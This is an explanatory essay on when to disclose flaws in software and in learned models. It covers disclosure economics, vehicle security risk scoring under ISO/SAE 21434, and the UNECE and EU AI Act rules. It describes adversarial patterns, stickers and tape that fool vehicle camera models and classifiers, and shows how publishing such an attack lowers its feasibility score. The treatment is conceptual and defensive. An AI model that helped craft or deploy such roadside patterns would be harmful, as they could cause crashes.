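*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) questioned the assumption, held by most people who find flaws, that an attacker will sooner or later find the same ones. Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw in a popular program. If the researcher announces it, attackers learn about it too, and they can use it against the many people who install repairs late or never. Call the damage from these attacks C_pub.

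If the researcher says nothing, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. In that case a few attackers exploit it privately, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and announces it, and then C_pub follows anyway. With p as the probability of rediscovery by an attacker, announcing the flaw reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the private phase does a quarter as much harm as the public one, p has to exceed 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 per cent. Rescorla expected the private phase to be fairly short, because an attacker who uses a flaw widely will eventually hit a system whose operators are watching.

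Rescorla's case for a low p assumes that people find flaws in random order. If a program has thousands of flaws and each is equally likely to turn up next, two people will seldom find the same one. He checked whether the supply of flaws was running out, using 1,391 flaws from a US government database. At the fastest rate the data supported, half the flaws would surface in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no shrinkage at all. Even if attackers eventually found every flaw, future harm would count for less than harm today. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, announcing a flaw now would be worthwhile only if its discovery by attackers would do at least 12 per cent more harm than the announcement.

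Rescorla acknowledged that his data were poor, and he limited his argument to routine announcements of new examples of familiar flaws. He thought research into new kinds of flaw might well be worth publishing. By that standard, the first paper on rings in Go was probably worth publishing, but another paper on stickers that fool a sign classifier might not be.

The balance also changes if a company can repair a flaw without revealing it. A carmaker could include retrained weights in a routine update without giving the reason. Rescorla noted persistent rumours that attackers take software repairs apart to find the flaws being repaired. Someone with both versions of a driving model could try something similar by running them on the same images and looking for cases where their outputs differ.

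### How often two people find the same flaw

Ozment tested Rescorla's assumption using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited someone with reporting 182 of the flaws, and at least 14 of these (7.7 per cent) had two or three independent finders before Microsoft released a fix. Fixes usually took less than three months. A typical wait of three months would imply about 0.3 rediscoveries per flaw per year, and a shorter wait would imply a higher rate.

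Under all of Ozment's explanations, people do not find flaws in a random order. Many finders use the same tools and examine the same small, security-critical parts of a program. When somebody discovers a new kind of flaw or a new place to look, others start looking too. For example, researchers published 22 flaws in image-processing libraries between August and October 2004.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 2,600 flaws and found a higher share of rediscoveries: 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for Android. For these two products, over 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

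According to the security company Flashpoint, the research organisation RAND found a much lower figure, about 5.7 per cent a year, and an average life of 6.9 years for a secret flaw. RAND studied flaws that their finders had kept private, whereas Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported to developers. This could explain some of the difference, because people who want to keep using a flaw may prefer one that others are unlikely to find.

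Counts of duplicate reports also leave out attackers, who don't report what they find, so the counts can't show how many attackers already knew of a flaw. They do show that some flaws are harder to find than others. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, used rediscovery to estimate how hard flaws are to find. It concluded, contrary to Rescorla, that finding and repairing flaws clearly makes an attacker's search harder.

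### Who learns more from an announcement

The slogans "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships" can't both be right everywhere. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire starts from this conflict and sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
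|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | public domain | open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | military | information sharing |

The case for openness, in the top right corner, assumes that attackers learn little they couldn't have found out on their own, that designers use the information to build better defences, and that those defences reach everyone who needs them. Swire expects the first assumption to hold where attackers can easily try many times, as they can against software they have at home. A hidden trap around a military base may work well against the first attack, but an attacker who can return every night will soon learn where it is.

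On this point, the open-source case applies well to a Go program that anyone can download, but less well to a production car. Tests on a real car are slow, so announcing a flaw may tell attackers something they would have struggled to discover.

Swire's other distinction concerns the defenders. Publication helps them most when there are many of them, nobody can reach them all privately, and nobody can order them to act. A robotaxi company can update or stop its whole fleet, so a private message to that company may be enough. If several hundred hospitals use the same model to read scans, and some bought it through other suppliers, the finder may have to publish the flaw to warn them all.

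### Five years with a known flaw

The choice depends on both rediscovery and repair, as an example with invented numbers shows. H is the harm per year while attackers know about an unrepaired flaw. If nobody publishes the flaw, attackers find it at random at a rate r of 0.3 a year, so they have a 26 per cent chance of finding it within one year and a 78 per cent chance within five. A repair takes one year and reaches 90 per cent of systems, so the harm afterwards is 0.1H a year.

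With immediate publication, attackers have a full year before the repair and four more years against the remaining systems:

H + 4 × 0.1H = 1.4H

When the flaw is secret for T years, the expected harm is

H × [T − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r]

The fraction is the average number of those years that pass before attackers find the flaw. With private notice, the flaw stays secret during the year of the repair, and the formula gives 0.14H. Publication then adds 4 × 0.1H, for a total of 0.54H. With silence and no repair, T is 5, attackers are unaware of the flaw for an average of 2.6 years, and the harm is 2.4H.

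The table adds a lower rate, close to RAND's figure, and a much higher one.

| Policy | r = 0.06 a year | r = 0.3 a year | r = 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| publish immediately, repair after a year | 1.4H | 1.4H | 1.4H |
| tell the developer, publish after the repair | 0.43H | 0.54H | 0.97H |
| silence, no repair | 0.68H | 2.4H | 4.5H |
| publish immediately, no repair possible | 5H | 5H | 5H |

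Giving private notice and then publishing works best at all three rates. Staying silent is better than publishing immediately only at the lowest rate, which is the situation Rescorla had in mind.

If no repair exists, the earlier ranking reverses, and silence is better than publication at 0.3 rediscoveries a year. Publication gives attackers all five years to exploit the flaw, so the expected harm is 5H, compared with 2.4H under silence. At two rediscoveries a year, attackers find the flaw themselves in six months on average, which raises the expected harm under silence to 4.5H, and its advantage nearly disappears.

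The example assumes that one attacker who finds the flaw privately does as much harm as everybody who might read about it. If private attackers did only a tenth as much harm, and nobody else heard of the flaw, the harm from silence would be 0.24H at the middle rate, compared with 0.41H for coordinated disclosure. Most of that 0.41H comes from attacks on systems that never received the repair. The assumption matters more for a flaw that thousands of people could use casually, such as the missing immobiliser in the Hyundais and Kias, than for one that interests only a few capable attackers.

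### Why a learned model is hard to repair

A programmer can often fix a mistake in ordinary software by correcting a few lines, but a flaw in a learned model usually can't be traced to particular lines. In the workshop report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) attribute flaws in AI models to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. This makes flaws hard to predict before training has finished, and nobody can test every input afterwards.

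Repairing such a flaw may require retraining the model, which can be very expensive and may not work. Retraining can also make the model worse on ordinary inputs, as adversarial training did with KataGo. If customers have adapted the model to their own data, each version may need its own repair, because attacks and defences may not carry over from one version to another. A hospital that had adapted the model, for example, would first have to find out whether its version had the flaw.

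Developers and the people who find flaws may even disagree about whether there is anything to repair. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person whose sunglasses make them harder for a face-recognition system to identify. The person might be attacking the system or might just be wearing sunglasses because they are outdoors. Mobileye made a similar objection to McAfee's tape. A software company can dispute a report too, but it usually knows more clearly what its program was supposed to do.

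Musser and colleagues expect that, where a full repair is impossible, developers will more often leave systems with known flaws in use and try to limit the damage. The five-year example can be adapted to this. Let s be the share of the yearly harm that a repair removes, which was 0.9 before. Coordinated disclosure then costs

0.14H + 4 × (1 − s) × H

At the middle rate of rediscovery, this is less than the 2.4H for silence only if s is above about 0.43. For immediate publication to be better than silence, s must be above about 0.65. A repair that reaches every car but stops only the published attack may not reach either threshold if attackers can quickly find a variant, as they did after KataGo's repairs.

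A fixed deadline is therefore risky for a learned model. It may expire before the developer has finished retraining, or after a repair that nobody has tested with an adaptive attack. Ozment describes a model by Cavusoglu and colleagues in which the best delay depends on how hard the repair is, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the product. Varying the delay seems sensible for AI, but a developer can always claim to need more time, so some deadline is probably necessary, even if it has to be much longer than 45 days.

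### What publication can do without a repair

Publication leads to 5H of harm only if everybody keeps using the flawed system for five years. Operators who learn about the flaw can restrict the system or withdraw it. If they withdrew it three months after publication, attackers would cause 0.25H of harm. Publication would cause less harm than silence as long as withdrawal took less than 2.4 years, ignoring the lost benefits of the system. Those benefits can be large, for example if a hospital gives up a model that catches cancers its doctors miss.

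Restricting how a flawed model is used is often enough. A carmaker could stop cruise control from accepting speed limits read by the camera, and an insurer could require a doctor to examine borderline moles before it pays for an operation. A private notice allows the same precautions, but only if the company acts on it. Tesla and Mobileye announced no repair after McAfee notified them privately, but once McAfee published the flaw, owners could at least stop using the camera's sign readings to set their cruise control.

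Someone who finds a flaw can also publish a warning but withhold the details that make an attack easy. This works best when the attack takes a lot of calculation. A clinic that learns from a warning that invisible noise can make a model classify a benign mole as malignant would still have to compute the noise. Withholding details works badly when the attack is simple, because any useful warning about the tape attack would have revealed most of what people needed to carry it out.

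Wang's team instead withheld the name of the production car that had missed a sign. This made it harder for attackers to choose a target, but owners also couldn't tell whether their car was vulnerable.

People who find AI flaws also have trouble knowing where to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes for general-purpose AI systems: a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers; disclosure programmes at AI companies that cover more than conventional security bugs and protect researchers from legal action; and a way to pass reports on to everyone whose system may be affected. The last proposal would help most when many companies' products use the same model, since a flaw reported to one company may exist in all the others' products. Hall and colleagues (2025) described AI disclosure practices as still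 developing and said that unclear, inconsistent policies left researchers at risk.

### Faster searches with AI

In 2026, several software projects questioned whether coordinated disclosure still worked when people used AI to find flaws. These flaws were in ordinary programs, where language models can find them by reading the code. In April, Stanley (2026) opened a discussion among open-source developers with a message titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, which described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models.

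Many of the reports overlap. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, replied that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw during the embargo, the period in which finder and developer keep it secret. In May, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that the project had received more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. He did not specify a period, but if it were three months, the rate would be about 1.6 rediscoveries a year, not far below the highest rate in the table.

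The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, a page of instructions for people reporting flaws, goes further and requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public. The kernel's security team has found that several researchers tend to discover such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called them "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. He also complained that a private list wastes time because people can't see each other's reports.

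One reason to keep some coordination, according to Bagnall, is that language models also make it easier to turn a repair or an announcement into a working attack, so users have less time to update after publication. He thought it more important than before that everyone install repairs at the same time, at least where the worry is opportunistic attackers with little skill. In the five-year example, increasing the rediscovery rate from 0.3 to two a year raises the harm from waiting for a repair from 0.54H to 0.97H. Immediate publication still causes more harm, 1.4H, as long as the repair takes a year. The Linux rule makes more sense for a project that can repair a bug in days.

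None of this measures how quickly AI can find flaws in a perception model, such as one that recognises pedestrians or tumours. A language model can find a missing check by reading a program's source code, but a perception model's weights are millions of numbers, and neither people nor language models can find flaws by reading them. Researchers already automate the search by following gradients or training an attacking program, and much of the cost is computing time. An AI system that designed better searches could reduce that cost, particularly for models with public weights.

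Rediscovery is also harder to count in perception models. Two attackers may exploit the same flaw with patterns that look nothing alike, so a developer may not notice that their reports describe one problem. Papers in 2025 and 2026 described striped patterns that fool stereo cameras, but the later researchers may have read the earlier work. AI may speed up the search for flaws less in production cars, because somebody would still have to test each suggested sticker on the road.

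## How a vehicle security standard scores what an attacker knows

Once someone has published an attack, the next attacker needs less time, skill and equipment than the first. In 2021, the standards bodies ISO and SAE International published ISO/SAE 21434, the main international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, which includes a method for scoring these differences in points. A carmaker that follows the standard lists the ways someone could attack a vehicle, rates the harm and feasibility of each, and combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. It then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

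### Points for difficulty

The standard doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility, but an annex gives three example methods. The *attack-potential* method, adapted from the security certification of computer products, scores five things an attacker needs. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces the annex's values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a month 4, up to six months 17, longer 19 |
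| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes finding the vulnerability, developing the attack and carrying it out. "Knowledge" means information about the design, so a carmaker's internal specification counts as confidential and a published manual as public.

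Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) use the same thresholds and the same points for expertise and equipment in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months. The example below gets the same ratings with either value.

### One pattern, scored twice

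Suppose a printed pattern beside the road makes one model of car misjudge the distance to an obstacle. An expert would need several months, the maker's confidential design documents and a specialised optical test bench to find the pattern. Then somebody posts it as a file that anyone can print, with instructions on where to place the printout. Reaching the roadside is equally easy before and after the file is posted.

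| Factor | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to six months: 17 | up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | confidential: 7 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | specialised: 4 | standard (a printer): 0 |
| **Total** | **35: very low** | **1: high** |

Publication changes four of the five factors and moves the rating from one end of the scale to the other, even though the car itself is unchanged. If the attack could cause major harm, the second-highest of the standard's four levels of harm, the risk value rises from 1 to 4 in its example risk matrix.

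Half of the 34-point drop comes from elapsed time. If followers still needed six months, the total would be 18 even with every other change, and the rating would rise only to medium. A warning that withholds the pattern could also lead to a medium rating, because an expert who needed another month, some restricted information and special equipment would score 4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 18.

The "before" score depends just as much on the assumptions. For stripes that fool a stereo camera, the most useful fact for an attacker is the distance between the lenses, which is often visible from outside, so knowledge might score 0. If an expert with special equipment could work out the attack in a month, the total would be 15 and the rating medium before anyone published anything.

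An analyst's assumption about time can change an attack's rating, as it does for McAfee's strip of tape. The project took 18 months (19 points) and needed experts (6, counting them as one), no inside information (0), easy access to a sign (1) and ordinary equipment (0). The total is 26, which means very low feasibility. But most of those months may have gone into other attacks. If the analyst allowed one month for the tape, the total would be 11, which means high feasibility even before publication. After publication, the total is 1 on either assumption.

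Breier and Hou work through a similar change for attacks on a car's computers. In one, an electromagnetic pulse disrupts the check that a computer makes before it accepts new software. The first attacker scores 27, or very low. Someone who follows a published procedure on a purchased spare unit scores 11, or high. The only difference is elapsed time, which falls from 17 points to 1. The second attacker must still be an expert, because the right position and timing for the pulse differ from one target to another. Someone who follows the procedure but has to remove the part from a stranger's car and put it back unnoticed scores 21, or low.

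### The first attacker and the followers

Kühr and colleagues applied the standard to dozens of published attacks on cameras. They rated the feasibility of the stop-sign sticker attack by Eykholt's team as low and gave it a risk value of 2 out of 5. On their scale, access to the model's weights adds 11 points, the need for several experts adds 8 and the window of opportunity adds 1, for a total of 20. That total reflects what Eykholt's team needed in 2017. Somebody who prints the published stickers needs neither the weights nor the experts, and would score only the 1 point for the window of opportunity.

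The lower score is right only if the printed stickers work on the car being assessed. When Wang's team tried published attacks on newer cars, 2 of 30 combinations succeeded. For the other 28, someone copying the attack would have to adapt it, and the score should include that work. An analyst therefore needs to know how well an attack transfers, which none of the five factors measures directly.

Breier and Hou propose scoring hardware attacks by default for a follower, who reuses the original attacker's work, unless evidence shows that every attacker has to repeat that work on each unit. Their reason is that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives procedures and extracted secrets time to spread. They also propose scoring the required knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and can't recover it from a spare unit.

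This applies Kerckhoffs's principle to the scoring. In the roadside example, scoring knowledge as public lowers the first attacker's total only from 35 to 28, so the attack's feasibility is still rated very low. Scoring a follower instead of the first attacker lowers the total to 1. Both rules are proposals and not part of the standard. A carmaker could adopt them for a vision model too, and give points for the model's resistance only after testers had tried an adaptive attack.

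Smartcard evaluators already separate the two kinds of attacker. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, scores the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it "once a script is published on the Internet". The evaluator assumes that someone else repeats the attack with full instructions. ENISA acknowledges this is a worst case, because rival criminal groups may not share what they find.

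The two smartcard scores are then added, so the original discovery still counts as a difficulty. But for a new type of attack, the certification body sets a date after which the effort of developing it no longer earns points. The vehicle standard has no such date. The smartcard rules also generally give no points for repeating an attack that has revealed a master key shared by every card. A flaw in a driving model is similar to such a key, because every car in the fleet has it.

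A carmaker can rely on a low rating more safely if it records the assumptions behind the rating and the events that would overturn them. In Breier and Hou's method, the decision is reopened when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components. For a vision model, such events might include leaked weights, a paper about a similar model, or a supplier's decision to sell the same camera to hobbyists. Under ISO/SAE 21434, makers are expected to keep watching for new threats, but the standard isn't explicit about how they should update an existing analysis.

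### A separate standard for accidents

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers failures that happen even though nothing in the car has broken, such as a camera misreading a scene in low sun. Engineers call this field *safety of the intended functionality*. The carmaker identifies the triggering conditions for these failures, estimates how often cars will meet them and how often harm will follow, and compares the result with a limit it has justified. The standard includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but leaves deliberate attacks to security standards.

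The flaw in the invented fleet from the first section could pass both the safety and the security analysis. It causes one crash per ten billion kilometres of ordinary driving, which is a tenth of the maker's limit if that limit is one per billion. The security team scores the same trigger as an unpublished roadside pattern and gets 35 points, which means very low feasibility. The risk value is then 1 for major harm and 2 for severe harm, which includes deaths, and the maker may well accept either.

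Both teams calculated correctly, but the safety team assumed that nobody would cause the trigger on purpose, and the security team assumed that it would stay difficult to find. If somebody publishes the pattern, an attacker can cause about two crashes in an hour by the roadside, but the safety team's figure stays the same.

The safety team's paperwork can make the security team's assumption about what an attacker knows false. An analysis under ISO 21448 produces a list of known triggers, and suppliers, test contractors and customers may need to see parts of it. Intel, for example, told customers in a white paper that fences and wire grids confuse its stereo cameras. Anyone who reads such a list can skip most of the search for triggers. It would be sensible for the security team to score each trigger on the list for an attacker who has read it. A trigger that this attacker could print and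 put up in a day would score about 1, but the attacker might still be unable to produce one that needs low sun and a wet road.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the safety standards to AI in road vehicles. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) It covers the data used to train and test a model, the ways the model can give wrong outputs, the argument that it is safe enough, and monitoring after the cars are on the road. A maker following it should ask, for example, whether the training and test data include enough railings and striped walls, which could uncover a flaw before an attacker does. But it mainly covers errors that arise without an attacker and largely leaves attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. The maker of the invented fleet could therefore still accept its flaw after two separate analyses.

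### What the law requires

Carmakers have no general legal duty to follow ISO/SAE 21434. But many countries, including those of the EU, require them to meet the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) before they can sell a new type of car. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard's. The regulation doesn't bind the robotaxi companies in San Francisco or Austin because the United States has not adopted it.

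The regulation requires a maker to have processes to keep its risk assessment current, monitor for new attacks and vulnerabilities, and check whether its protections still work against them. This monitoring must be continual and include cars that customers already own. The duties last until no vehicle of that type is in use, even if production ended years earlier. If somebody publishes a working roadside pattern, a maker can't rely on the very low rating it gave the attack during development.

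When a vulnerability requires a response, the maker must mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe". The regulation doesn't specify a number of days, which is understandable for a learned model that may need retraining but leaves room for delay. At least once a year, the maker must report what its monitoring has found and confirm that its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate for the maker's security management system. The maker needs this certificate, which lasts at most three years, to get new approvals.

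An authority would have reasonable grounds to apply the UNECE regulation to roadside patterns. The regulation's list of threats includes interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and a maker must also assess any other relevant risk. A maker might still argue that a printed pattern isn't a cyber attack, as Mobileye argued that McAfee's tape wasn't an attack. UNECE defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a poster doesn't obviously fit that description.

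The EU's AI Act is more explicit about attacks on models. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against poisoned training data or pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make the model err. For a medical classifier, such inputs would include the altered photograph of a mole. The article is less clear about a dermatologist who alters the photograph, since the clinic is an authorised user.

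Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in cars, which the act leaves to the EU's separate vehicle rules. The act only requires the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing certain new vehicle rules about AI safety components. The act's own high-risk list does include AI systems that serve as safety components in managing road traffic, so a system that controls traffic lights could have to meet Article 15.

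These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as traffic management, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU product-safety law, such as many medical devices.

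### Doubts about the scores

The attack-potential method gives exact totals from rough judgements. Breier and Hou point out that the ranges for high, medium and low feasibility are only 14, 6 and 5 points wide, while the published state of knowledge can move a hardware attack's score by up to 16 points. They cite industry work by Greiner and colleagues reporting that the method's results are inconsistent and often don't match reality. Analysts disagree especially about what "window of opportunity" means. Kühr and colleagues, for example, measure it by the distance from which an attack works, so an attack from up to 100 metres counts as having an unlimited window.

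Kühr and colleagues also leave elapsed time out of their totals, because they think it makes little sense for attacks that exploit the properties of hardware. But they keep thresholds designed for five factors. Adding 17 points for several months of work would raise the total for the stop-sign stickers from 20 to 37 and change the rating from low to very low. Two careful teams that agree about an attack can therefore rate it differently if only one of them counts elapsed time.

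The other two methods in the annex are more consistent but include fewer factors. One is based only on where the attacker has to be, and rates an attack high if it works over a network and very low if it requires physical access. The other adds the attack's complexity and a few other factors, but its formula gives any attack that requires physical access at most 0.91, and scores up to 1.05 count as very low. A roadside pattern fits these categories badly, since the attacker stands near the car but never touches it. If an analyst classes it as physical, both methods rate it very low even after millions of people have downloaded the file.

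Critics also disagree about whether the scores make attacks look too hard or too easy. Like Wang's team, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) doubt in *Crash Course* that real attackers have the access many published attacks require. Even an attack that needs only the model's outputs may require the attacker to own the target's vision system. They add that an attacker who puts up a patch has to know which road the victim will take. This matters for an attack on one person, but an attacker who doesn't care whom they hurt can choose any busy road.

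Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, worried about the opposite error in the computer-product evaluations from which the vehicle method comes. He argued that evaluators lagged behind the real world, and that they had limited resources while attackers collectively did not. Under the rules for the less demanding evaluations, evaluators did not have to assume that an attacker knew the contents of particular conference papers or university theses. A product could therefore pass even if a method of attacking it was already publicly available.

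Even a perfectly accurate score would leave out much of the risk. None of the five factors measures whether anyone wants to carry out the attack, which *a* represented in the formulas for the invented fleet. McAfee's tape scores 1 point, but few people seem to have had any reason to use it. The score also leaves out the number of cars an attack can reach. The top level of the safety scale is life-threatening or fatal injury, so an attack that could kill one person gets the same rating as one that could kill fifty.

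An attack's rating can also be irrelevant if there is an easier way to cause the same harm. Breier and Hou say that one attack *dominates* another if it can cause all the same damage and needs no more of any factor. If anyone can cause a crash by dropping a brick from a bridge, fixing the vision model may do little to reduce crashes. But the comparison holds only if the consequences are the same. A brick hits one car and leaves evidence, whereas a printed pattern can fool many cars and look like graffiti.
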